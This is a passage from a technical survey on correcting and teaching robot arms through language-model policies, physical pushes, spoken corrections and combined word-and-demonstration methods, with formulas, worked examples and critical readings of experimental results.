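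The gap between 66% and 9% comes from comparing showing with telling on a trained robot policy, whose grasp of language may be narrow, so it may not hold for a model like Astra. Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in *VICTR*. They trained the policy π0.5 to use demonstrations in context, picking out the part of the recording that matches how far the robot has got. On eight unfamiliar tasks, success rose from 6.2% for ordinary π0.5 to 23.8%. When they gave Astra ten demonstrations of two of these tasks, it did hardly any better than without them. Either way, it put a square on a peg once in five attempts and never managed to sort a set of items into containers. Their explanation is that π0.5 learns from a demonstration what an unfamiliar task requires, while Astra can already work this out from the instruction, though the test of Astra was tiny.

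### What a trained policy adds

Demonstrations can also guide the arm through a second model trained on them. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compares direct control by Astra with a hybrid in which π0.5 proposes a stretch of movement and Astra either lets the first part run or replaces it with a short correction. On ten RoboDojo tasks, direct control succeeded in 13 of 50 trials (26%) and the hybrid in 24 (48%).

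The hybrid's π0.5 had extra training on RoboDojo tasks and supplied 85.6% of the movement steps. It wasn't enough alone, since its published results imply a success rate of about 16% on the same mix of tasks. Astra's corrections made up only the other 14.4%, but they could redirect the arm to the right object or prepare a grasp that π0.5 could then complete.

The advantage disappeared when the trained movements fit the task less well. On RoboLab, a set of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks for which π0.5 had no specific training, direct control succeeded in 98% of trials, the hybrid in 92% and π0.5 alone in 36%. The hybrid did best with simulated five-fingered hands, where π0.5 had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. It scored 61.6 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 alone and 16.6 for direct control. A language model apparently needs demonstrations to make fingers work together,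 but not to pick something up and put it somewhere.

### Which part of the claim survives?

A sentence may fail to settle which objects it refers to, how far or how hard to move, or whether the movement is possible. Identifying the objects is the problem that direct control has done most to solve, since a model can connect words to particular things in a room without any robot demonstrations. Macesanu and colleagues report that Astra always identified the right objects and their roles, even on a robot it had never been trained on. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra putting batteries on the nearest plate and folding a towel in the order it was told.

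Astra turns words into metres and degrees at every step, which shows that general knowledge can supply numbers the speaker never gave, but their accuracy depends on what the robot measures. In three examples from Zhou and colleagues, Astra's distance estimates were wrong by 2 to 4 cm on average, which is accurate enough for handling a mug but far too inaccurate for putting a coin in a slot. In their tests of touch on five tasks, such as inserting a plug, text conveyed the measured forces better than pictures did. Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with cameras alone, 30% with pictures from touch sensors added, and 50% when the same forces were given as written numbers. Slow decisions are a harder limit. Zhou and colleagues' RoboDojo trials took 28 minutes on average.

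The claim is strongest when the question is whether a movement is possible. Astra opened a drawer, which then blocked the bowl it was supposed to put inside. In another task, it gripped a block correctly but then turned its wrist to a joint limit and couldn't insert the block. It had interpreted both requests correctly, so a clearer description of the goal would not have helped. Recorded actions reduced such problems but didn't eliminate them. Even with demonstrations, Astra failed all four versions of a task that involved laying a package in a drawer and closing the drawer.

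## When a robot goes wrong, is it better to speak or to push?

A robot that copies demonstrations or takes its targets from a language model will sometimes reach for the wrong bowl, or close its gripper a few centimetres too high above the right one. Someone who sees this can push the arm or say what is wrong. What the robot learns depends on whether the correction changes the weights of a reward function, the next movement, or a program that the robot will reuse.

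### How a push changes the reward

A push moves one point of the arm's path at one moment. The robot of Losey and colleagues works out the path the person would have preferred by bending the one it had planned:

bent path = planned path + μ · A⁻¹ · U

U contains the force of the push at the moment it happens and zeros everywhere else, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours. Without these links, the push would move only one point on the path. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues use, the ends of the path stay fixed and the shift fades on either side of the push.

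The robot then adds up each feature along both paths and moves the weights by the difference:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ(bent) − Φ(planned))

Φ is the list of feature totals, and α sets how fast the robot learns. The rule comes from looking for the weights that maximise

θ · (Φ(bent) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

The first term favours weights that score the bent path well above the planned one, and the second penalises large changes to the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The robot keeps only its single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible reward function, so the calculation is fast enough to run while the person is still pushing.

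Here is an example with invented numbers. The planned path has five points, 20 cm apart in a straight line, and the third is directly above the middle of a laptop. The person pushes the arm 20 cm sideways at that point, so the second and fourth points move 10 cm. The two features are the distance from the laptop, divided by 40 cm, and how upright the cup is, where 1 means fully upright. The push also tips the cup slightly.

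| Feature | Path | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | Planned | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Distance from laptop | Bent | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 3.62 |
| Cup upright | Planned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Cup upright | Bent | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4.60 |

Suppose the weights start at 0 for the laptop and 0.5 for the cup, and α is 0.5. The laptop's weight rises to 0 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, which is what the person wanted. The cup's weight falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30, so the robot now gives less priority to keeping the coffee in the cup. If two more pushes had the same effects, this weight would reach −0.10 and the robot would choose motions that tilt the cup.

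The method works well when the person does want everything the push changes. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, the robot kept away from a laptop by itself after four pushes. A robot that bent its path after each push but didn't change its weights needed more pushes.

Ten people also corrected a real arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. A robot that learned from their pushes required significantly less force and less time than one that yielded to each push and then went back to its plan. People rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, though they didn't find it any more predictable. But each task had only one feature that could be wrong, so the robot had little chance to learn the wrong lesson from a push.

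### When a push changes too much

Losey and colleagues try to avoid side effects by updating only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, that feature is the distance from the laptop, so the laptop's weight still rises to 0.31 and the cup's weight stays at 0.5. This works only if the intended change is the largest. If the push had lowered the cup's total by 0.8, the robot would have cut the cup's weight to 0.1 and learned nothing about the laptop.

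In a simulation, a clumsy person who wanted the cup nearer the table also tended to pull it towards their body. They had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments when it learned from all the features at once, and 3.56 when it learned from one at a time.

The results with twelve real people were more mixed. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle better but left the height further from what people had tried to teach, perhaps because some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it. In both tasks, the method led to fewer updates in the wrong direction and people felt they had less to undo, but they didn't push significantly less.

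*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) takes another approach and interprets several pushes together, because successive pushes may be connected. For instance, someone might move the cup away from the laptop and then straighten the cup.

### Adding corrections to demonstrations

A person can combine pushing with other ways of teaching. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* trains one reward model on demonstrations, corrections and preferences, without requiring a list of features. A neural network learns to score what the person did above slightly altered versions of it. For a correction, it also learns to score the corrected stretch of movement above the one it replaced. For a preference, it only learns to score the path the person chose above the one they rejected.

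In simulations where the robot received exactly six inputs, a mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences taught it better than six inputs of any one kind or any pair of kinds. The next best results came from corrections alone or corrections with demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating its model between corrections, so each new correction can address what is still wrong. The demonstrations all came before the first update.

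Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm. The combined method matched their aims better than two of the three other learning methods on every task, and better than all three when the task was to stay away from the person. The other methods also learned in different ways, so this doesn't show that the combination was responsible. Two of the other methods let people correct part of the movement instead of giving another full demonstration. Everyone chose to keep demonstrating, because the robot was still far from doing the task after two demonstrations, and a correction is most useful once the robot is nearly right.

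The new method works without a list of features. In simulations where the list included every relevant feature, the older methods that used it did as well or better. When a feature was missing, the new method usually did better, because the older ones treated every push as evidence about the features on the list.

### Three ways to use a spoken correction

A robot can measure the force of a push, but it needs some way to turn a sentence into a change in behaviour. In *No, to the Right* (2023), the person and the robot share control of the arm, and a spoken correction adjusts the help the robot gives. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* that shared control needs a person to take part in every attempt.

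*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lets a person correct a robot by describing the movement it should make. Its policy first predicts a phrase for the next bit of movement, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the action from the phrase, the task and the camera image. Software generated more than 2,500 such phrases from recordings of the arm's movements, so nobody had to write labels. When the robot goes wrong, the person types a better phrase or presses a key for a common one, and the policy predicts the action from that phrase instead.

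The phrase "move arm left" doesn't give a speed or an exact direction, so the policy fills these in from the scene. Given this phrase, the robot moved a packet of oatmeal over a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another. When a person corrected it live, the robot succeeded nearly every time on eight difficult tasks.

Belkhale and colleagues also trained the policy on these corrections and compared the result with training an older policy, RT-2, on corrections by remote control. Both received 30 corrected attempts per task:

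| Policy and type of correction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-2, remote control | 25% | 13% |

This is weak evidence that speaking is better than physical correction. The two policies were different from the start, there was only one round of corrections, and people steered the arm with virtual-reality equipment instead of pushing it. The comparison also measures what a network learned afterwards, which is a poor measure of how well each correction worked at the time. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the remote-control movements were too unlike the training data. When someone corrects the robot with a phrase, the policy still produces the movement itself, so the robot only has to learn when to use each phrase. When they also trained the action step on the phrase corrections, success rose by only 9 points, to about 49%.

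The same arrangement limits what the person can fix. If they ask for "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, they can only type another phrase, which Belkhale and colleagues note can be slower than remote control.

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) has two models, as in Hi Robot, and uses spoken corrections to retrain the higher-level one, which gives instructions to the model that moves the arms. On three long tasks for a two-armed robot, this raised the success rate by 20% with no other new training data. When people corrected the robot live, which amounts to having a nearly perfect instruction-giver, it did only slightly better than the retrained system, so most of the remaining errors came from the model that moves the arms.

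### What one sentence fixed

These systems were designed to accept corrections. Kwon and colleagues wanted to know what a sentence can do for a finished policy that nobody retrains. They took two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and ran them on 90 simulated tasks with 74 different instructions, none of which the models had trained on. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60, which makes 133 failing pairs of instruction and model. One annotator sorted them into four types:

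| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, takes the one in the middle of the image | 47% | 50% |
| Wrong perception | Asked for the milk, takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong amount | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | Completes the first step and gives up on the second | 5% | 7% |

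Their method applies only to wrong amounts. A person watches a video of the failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, turns this into a direction, a size and a time window. "Slightly" becomes 30–50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" 50–80% and "much" 80–100%. The robot adds this offset to the policy's own actions during the window:

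corrected action = policy's action + offset

The offset ramps up and then back down, and after that the policy runs without it. In one task, π0.5 got stuck at the top drawer with a bowl until time ran out. Moving the arm further down during the first half second let it finish, and the same correction fixed nine of the task's ten failures.

On familiar tasks, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures, which raised success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On unfamiliar tasks, they recovered 33 of 328, which raised success from 27.1% to 34.4%. The recovery rate was lower on unfamiliar tasks because most of those failures were of the other three types. Where the amount was wrong, the corrections recovered about half of the failures (33 of 64), although the researchers had written corrections for only four of the 13 instructions.

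The simulated results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers retried only failed attempts. Some would probably have succeeded on a second try without any correction, and an offset can also spoil an attempt that would have worked. When the researchers applied the same offset to all 50 attempts at a task with a mug and a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successes to fail.

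The test on a real arm doesn't have this problem, because the robot used the correction in every trial. The researchers moved the robot's base, which made it miss its grasps:

| Task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object, first condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, familiar object, second condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
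| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Fold a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stack boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten trials in a row. This worked because the robot missed in much the same way each time. The recovery rate was lowest in a simulated drawer-closing task, where the robot failed differently in every attempt.

### Could a model write the sentence?

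Kwon and colleagues also gave the videos to GPT-5 mini and asked it to write the corrections. It recovered none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts each. They conclude that human corrections are valuable because people can sense how large the miss was and when it happened. The result is slightly odd because a few failures should disappear by luck on a second try, so the model's corrections may have done harm.

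GPT-5 mini is also a small, old model, and the researchers gave it only a simple prompt. They doubt that a stronger model would do much better, because GPT-6 Astra was weak at precise control in its first tests on RoboDojo. But Wang and colleagues later roughly doubled Astra's precision score without retraining it, so it is still unclear whether a stronger model would do much better.

The study has other limits. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how well an ordinary user would judge the size and timing of an error. They didn't compare the sentence with a second attempt without any correction, or with buttons for direction and size. The robot also doesn't learn anything. It replays the offset as written, so if someone moves the base again, the user has to write another sentence.

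The finding that a sentence could reach only 22% or 23% of the failing instructions reflects a limit of this method rather than of speech. The method can only turn a correction into a distance along or around an axis. "No, the other bowl" is a clear correction, but no such distance means "the other bowl" wherever the bowls are, so the conversion loses information that the words contain. Kwon and colleagues say that corrections can redirect the target or the plan in systems trained to follow them.

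The percentages also depend on the test. Many of the simulated instructions asked the robot to pick one of several identical bowls by its position, which causes many misunderstandings. After the researchers moved the real robot's base, every pick-and-place failure was a missed grasp.

### Corrections that become skills

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system that converts corrections into code. As in Code as Policies, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) writes the robot's program. When the program fails, the person says what went wrong, and the model rewrites it using their words and a record of what the robot did. The model also stores the correction as a skill, a short rule or piece of code that it reads before writing any later program.

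In one example, the person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf" and not to let go too high or finish without letting go. The resulting skill lowers the box by up to 25 cm, stops when the arm meets a resistance of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The person described an event without giving a height or force, and the robot could detect that event because engineers had provided a routine that stops on contact.

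Chen and colleagues tested the value of human corrections by letting an expert correct the robot up to five times on each of eight tasks, then running the final program ten times per task. The robot succeeded in 65 of 80 trials, compared with 30 when a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead and 29 for π0.5. The two kinds of correction did equally well when the robot put a banana on a plate or a block in a basket. The expert's were far better when the robot had to remove a cloth before picking up a banana (eight successes against none) or put a slippery baseball in a bucket (ten against four).

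Chen and colleagues give two reasons. A person can see at once that the gripper is letting go too far above a surface, even when the depth camera is wrong. People also know things about objects that a picture may not show. For example, they know that a baseball slips if the gripper closes quickly.

Six people then taught the robot to stand a cup on a table, and the researchers tested whether the skills it learned helped it stand a pasta box on a shelf. Without new corrections, the robot failed for all six people when it lacked these skills and succeeded for four when it had them. When people could correct it during the second task, the skills reduced the average number of times it needed help from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial.

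The robot learned only from errors that happened to occur. The routine that chooses grasps is unreliable, and if it worked by luck during the first task, nobody corrected it and the robot had no skill for handling a later failure. The robot failed on the second task for only two people, both among the three who had given just one correction. With six people in total, this is only a hint about how many corrections are enough.

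### Matching the correction to the error

None of these experiments had the same people correct the same errors on the same robot both by speaking and by pushing. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it suggests that the better method depends on the error.

When a robot reaches for the wrong object, speaking is usually better. "The bowl nearest the wall" identifies the right object and still applies after someone rearranges the table. If the person pushes the arm towards that bowl, the robot may learn to choose that bowl, to avoid the first one, or to keep to the right. But speaking works only if the words reach a part of the system that uses them. ARCHITECT passes descriptions to a separate object detector, whereas many vision-language-action models go for the familiar object whichever one the instruction names. With such a robot, taking hold of the arm may be the only way to rescue the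 attempt.

When a robot's plan is wrong because it leaves out a step, it is better to speak, for example by saying "take the cloth off first". This works only if the system has a level that chooses the steps. A push can't convey the missing step because it only changes a movement the robot is already making. If the robot lacks the skill for one of the steps, it probably needs a demonstration instead.

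When a robot gets the amount wrong, the better correction depends on whether the error repeats. If the arm is too close to the laptop just once, a push shows how far it should move and when, and is quicker than writing a sentence. If the robot misses every grasp by the same few centimetres, one sentence can correct a whole run of attempts, as Kwon and colleagues showed. A push can also affect later attempts if the robot learns reward weights from it, but then the push's unintended effects carry over too, unless the robot can tell which change the person meant.

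**Wrong force.** In the method of Losey and colleagues, the force of a push only determines how far the robot's path bends. Pushing harder moves the cup further from the laptop but doesn't change how tightly the gripper holds it. Saying "gently" doesn't tell the robot how much force to use either. Judging from the pasta box example, a spoken correction works better if it names something the robot can sense, such as the moment the box touches the shelf.

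## What is gained by using words and physical teaching together?

Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop may also say "watch the laptop". The words single out the laptop and the push shows how far to move, so each could supply information the other lacks. This suggests that people could use words to tell the robot which features matter, and physical teaching to show it how to move and how much each feature counts. In the weighted sum that scores a trajectory, words would determine the features φ and physical teaching would set the weights θ.

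Using words and physical teaching together may work better than using either alone, but this is only a hypothesis. The main evidence comes from Masked IRL, FLEX and QuickLAP, three recent systems built by researchers at MIT. Using both isn't always better, though. In some of the RoboDojo tests, adding a demonstration to the instruction lowered GPT-6 Astra's success.

### One sentence and one demonstration

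In an earlier experiment, *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) specified new tasks to a simulated robot arm with a demonstration and a sentence at once. The arm had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. If the demonstration puts a cup into a red container at the front left and the containers later change places, the robot can't tell whether to use the red one, the front one or the left one. A sentence that mentions the red container resolves the ambiguity. The demonstration helps identify the object, because the robot can see what the arm picked up even if it has never encountered a phrase like "trapezoidal prism".

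Yu and Mooney trained a policy on about 200 such tasks and tested it on others that named new objects, colours or shapes. In an easier test, only the colours and shapes were new.

| What the robot received | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| One demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% |

Combining language with demonstrations worked best in each test, though a robot that reliably moved a random object into a random container would succeed 16.7% of the time. On the harder test, the demonstration-only policy matched the combination only after extra training on 50 demonstrations of each new task. Adding a sentence therefore replaced many demonstrations, at least for a policy this weak.

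The roles of words and demonstration don't fully fit the hypothesis, because the demonstration often identified the object, which is part of what matters. What each added depended on which words the robot already knew. The experiment also doesn't show how well people would combine the two, because the sentences followed a fixed template and a program produced the demonstrations.

### Telling the robot what to ignore

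Hwang and colleagues use language to narrow down what a robot learns from demonstrations. Their system, Masked IRL, describes each moment of the mug task with 19 numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A network given all 19 can learn accidental patterns. For example, if the person sat on the right in every demonstration, the network might learn that the mug should go to the right of the laptop only when someone is there.

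To prevent this, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). For "stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the hand and the laptop should count. The robot then learns a reward r that makes the following total as small as possible:

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The second part is the masking loss, averaged over the demonstrations:

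L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here ℓ is the instruction, s is the state at one moment, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to its j-th number. Any resulting change in the reward is penalized unless that number is relevant, in which case the factor 1 − mⱼ is zero.

In an invented example, the network's reward rises by 0.6 for each metre further from the laptop and by 0.4 for each metre closer to the person. If the noise moves the person half a metre closer, the reward changes by 0.2. With λ = 10, the value used in the simulations, this adds a penalty of 2 to the total. The network can avoid the penalty by giving the person's position no weight and accounting for the detour with the laptop alone.

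Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant would be simpler, but any relevant number marked by mistake would then be lost. In the simulations, deletion worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model. The penalty was much less sensitive to wrong marks, presumably because the demonstrations could still make the reward depend on a number that the language model had wrongly marked irrelevant.

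When the instruction is as vague as "Stay away", a second language model (GPT-5) receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path stays further from the laptop than the shortest path does, but about as far from the table and the person, the model should complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If the path avoids two objects, the model can return two sentences. In this step the demonstration determines which object matters, whereas the hypothesis is that words do this.

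Hwang and colleagues trained Masked IRL in simulation on 40 of their 242 combinations of wishes and then adapted it to 30 others. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than a network that received the instruction without the masking loss, and that network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Because both had the same sentences and demonstrations, the result shows that it matters how a system uses a sentence, but not how much the sentence adds to demonstrations alone.

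With vague instructions, the list of completed sentences included the right one 76.4% of the time. These were fairly easy cases, with a single wish about one of three objects and ten demonstrations for each. Completing the sentences also improved the language model's marks. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and unnecessary marks (1 is perfect), was 0.67 with vague sentences, 0.78 with completed ones and 0.88 with sentences that were clear from the start. Masked IRL with completed sentences picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the plain network with vague ones. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate round, which a robot in someone's home could not identify.

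For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The system then chose the best recorded trajectory for preferences it had not trained on. Compared with the plain network, its choices lost 44.8% less reward with the language model's marks and 59.4% less with perfect marks. Errors in the language model's marks therefore removed about a quarter of the improvement that perfect marks gave.

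### Adding, widening and removing features

Masked IRL can only choose among numbers that are already in the state. Other systems let the robot acquire new features. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, describe a method called ALGAE, which starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal:

1. The robot learns weights for its current features from the demonstrations and plans its best path.
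2. A language model compares this path with a demonstration and names one feature that would explain the difference, such as the distance from the laptop.
3. The language model writes code that measures the feature, and the robot adds it to the list.
4. The robot repeats these steps until its own path is close enough to the demonstration.

With ALGAE, the user doesn't have to say anything. In simulated tests with a coffee cup and a laptop that had moved since training, ALGAE scored 0.93 on a scale from the worst path (0) to the best (1). A language model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration scored 0.61, and learning from the raw state without named features scored 0.38. When the user wanted the robot to keep away from a person who had moved, ALGAE and the language model alone both scored 0.53. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot's path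 was close enough, which isn't possible when the user's wish is unknown.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also starts from demonstrations without a spoken explanation. A language model compares them with the shortest path and infers a purpose, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When a new object appears, the model checks whether it plays the same role as an object from training. After a demonstration of packing a paintbrush for an art class, the robot can pack modelling clay, whereas matching by appearance would favour a dish scrubber and matching by name would favour a toothbrush.

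A robot can sometimes work out which features matter from movement alone if a language model supplies common sense. But the model has to guess the person's reason, and Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only when that guess matches what the person wants.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that asks the person for that reason instead. FLEX follows the division of labour most strictly, since spoken or typed corrections change only the list of features and demonstrations set only the weights. Suppose a robot that carries coffee has a feature for its distance from a bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

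- **Add.** A language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it names the distance from the laptop as a new feature and writes code to measure it.
- **Generalise.** The model works out the purpose, which is to prevent damage from spills, and widens the feature to cover all electronic devices.
- **Mask.** The model goes through the list, asks of each feature whether the task needs it, and removes the bowl.

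The robot then fits new weights to the demonstrations. It can tell that a phone is electronic because the researchers gave every object a list of properties, so these experiments do not test whether the robot can recognise an unfamiliar device.

A sequence of five corrections illustrates why all three operations can be useful. A person says "Go near the bowl", wrongly thinking that the bowl matters, and then asks the robot not to spill on the laptop. When someone puts the bowl next to the laptop, the two features pull the arm in opposite directions, so the person tells the robot to ignore the bowl. A phone then appears beside the laptop. The robot avoids both and the person is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for the phone. This mistake becomes visible only when someone removes the laptop and the robot carries coffee over the phone. Correct behavior is therefore weak evidence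 that a robot has learned the reason for it.

The researchers tested the operations in small simulated grid worlds, with corrections such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The table gives the reward on the same scale from 0 to 1, for tasks that required one operation or all three:

| Method | Add | Generalise | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE, adding only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
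| A long list, masking only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

FLEX's lead is partly due to the test design, because the researchers defined the tasks by the operations each one required. The comparison with the method in the last row is more informative. That method used the same language model and could make any change to the list, but did worse without the separate steps. When each step was run separately, adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

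Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other things unchanged. They rated it significantly higher than the masking-only method only for understanding their intent. Ratings for ease of use and for how well the robot worked with them did not differ significantly. Participants watched the goal path on a screen and supplied no demonstrations. When the researchers later combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of each sequence. The study therefore tested ordinary people's corrections, but not whether the same people could also supply the demonstrations.

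FLEX's strict division also loses information. It assumes that a correction carries no information about the weights, so if someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further". Because the laptop is already on the list, the correction changes nothing, and the person has to give another demonstration to convey what they just said.

### A push and a sentence at the same moment

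QuickLAP drops this assumption. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a physical correction with whatever the person says while making it, and let the words influence the size of the change. The robot works out how the push changed each feature, as in the method of Losey and colleagues. A language model then receives these changes and the sentence, and produces three things for each feature:

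- r, which is 1 if the sentence is about this feature and 0 if it isn't
- μ, the change in the feature's weight that the sentence seems to ask for
- m, the model's confidence in μ, from 0 to 1

For each feature, the robot looks for the new weight θ that maximises

θ · ΔΦ − Λ(θ − θ_old)² / 2 − (θ − θ_old − μ)² / 2σ²

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature. The first two terms are the push-only rule, with Λ controlling how strongly the weight stays where it was. Λ is very large when r = 0, which all but freezes the weight. The third term pulls the change towards μ, and σ² is small when the language model is confident. Setting the derivative to zero gives

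θ_new = θ_old + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

In the earlier five-point example, the push raised the total distance from the laptop by 0.62 but also taught the robot to care less about spilling. Suppose the person also says "stay away from the laptop". The sentence isn't about the cup, so the cup's weight stays at 0.5. For the laptop, let Λ = 2, which matches the earlier learning rate, and let the language model propose μ = 0.8. With σ² = (1 − m)² / m², a simplified version of the formula in the paper, the result depends on the confidence:

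| Confidence m | σ² | Increase in the laptop's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

At low confidence, the robot learns almost what the push alone would have taught it (0.31). At high confidence, it nearly adopts the language model's number. To keep that number from getting too large, the system limits μ to five times the change that the push made to the feature, so if the push didn't affect a feature, the sentence can't change its weight.

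Abi Nader and colleagues compared several versions in a driving simulator, where a simulated person steered away from traffic cones and said things like "Be careful" or "Steer clear of the cone". One version is a direct test of the division of labour, because it uses the sentence only to select features and leaves the size of the change to the steering. The table shows the error in the learned weights after four corrections:

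| Scene | Steering only | Words select features | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, with a car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Selecting features helped in every scene, but accounted for only about 28% to 56% of the full improvement. With a simulated robot arm it hardly helped. The error was 0.102 with pushes only, 0.100 when words selected the features and 0.044 with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the language model also propose how much the weights should change, which the strict division of labour rules out. Some of that gain may simply come from larger steps, since μ can be several times the change the push made. The paper's headline reduction in error of over 70% applies to the two simplest roads, and on the other two, error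 fell by 23% and 35%.

In these simulations, the physical correction was needed mainly to make sense of the sentence. A version that left the correction out of the formula did as well as the full one, with an error of 0.202 compared with 0.206 when there were four lanes. But its language model was still given information about how the correction had changed each feature. When the researchers withheld this information as well, the error rose, since "Careful!" could then refer to almost anything.

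Tests with real users gave a clearer reason to keep the correction in the formula. Fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel and their voices to teach a simulated car, trying three versions of the system in varying order. The full version learned behaviour significantly closer to the target than either the steering-only version (p = 0.040) or the one without steering in the formula (p = 0.015), and people preferred it to both. The simulated sentences had closely matched the robot's features, but people said things like "move to the right lane", for which the robot had no feature. The language model's confidence was then lower, and the steering had more influence on what the car learned.

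People also found the full version easier to understand and more collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. In a pilot study with twelve experts and a simulated robot arm, the full version showed no clear advantage over the version without the push in the formula, so the benefit may depend on how loosely people speak.

The results suggest that the division between "which feature" and "how much" is too sharp. *TacStyle* (2026) goes further and uses language to adjust how a robot with touch sensors acts, as in "pick the bottle *gently*". An instruction like this lacks a scale, but a language model can propose one if its input includes what the robot has just done and what the person changed.

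### Contradictions, wrong guesses and missing words

In the driving study, one person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. QuickLAP's formula averages such contradictory signals without detecting the contradiction. If the push in the laptop example had gone the wrong way, with ΔΦ = −0.62, the laptop's weight would fall by 0.30 at a confidence of 0.1, rise by 0.06 at 0.5 and rise by 0.77 at 0.9. The middle result is reasonably safe because the robot learns almost nothing, but the safety of the other two depends on how reliable the language model's confidence is. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that it is reliable and have not tested this separately. They also didn't measure how well the system handles contradictions in general.

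Another approach gives one channel priority. *JEDI* (2026) describes a policy that takes a sentence and recorded demonstrations as input, follows the sentence where it is explicit and uses the demonstrations for the rest. When the sentence didn't mention the order in which to move objects, the robot kept to the demonstrated order in 84.1% of simulated attempts. When the sentence conflicted with the demonstrations, a real robot followed the sentence in 6 of 10 trials after one demonstration by a human hand, and in 8 of 10 after eight demonstrations by a robot.

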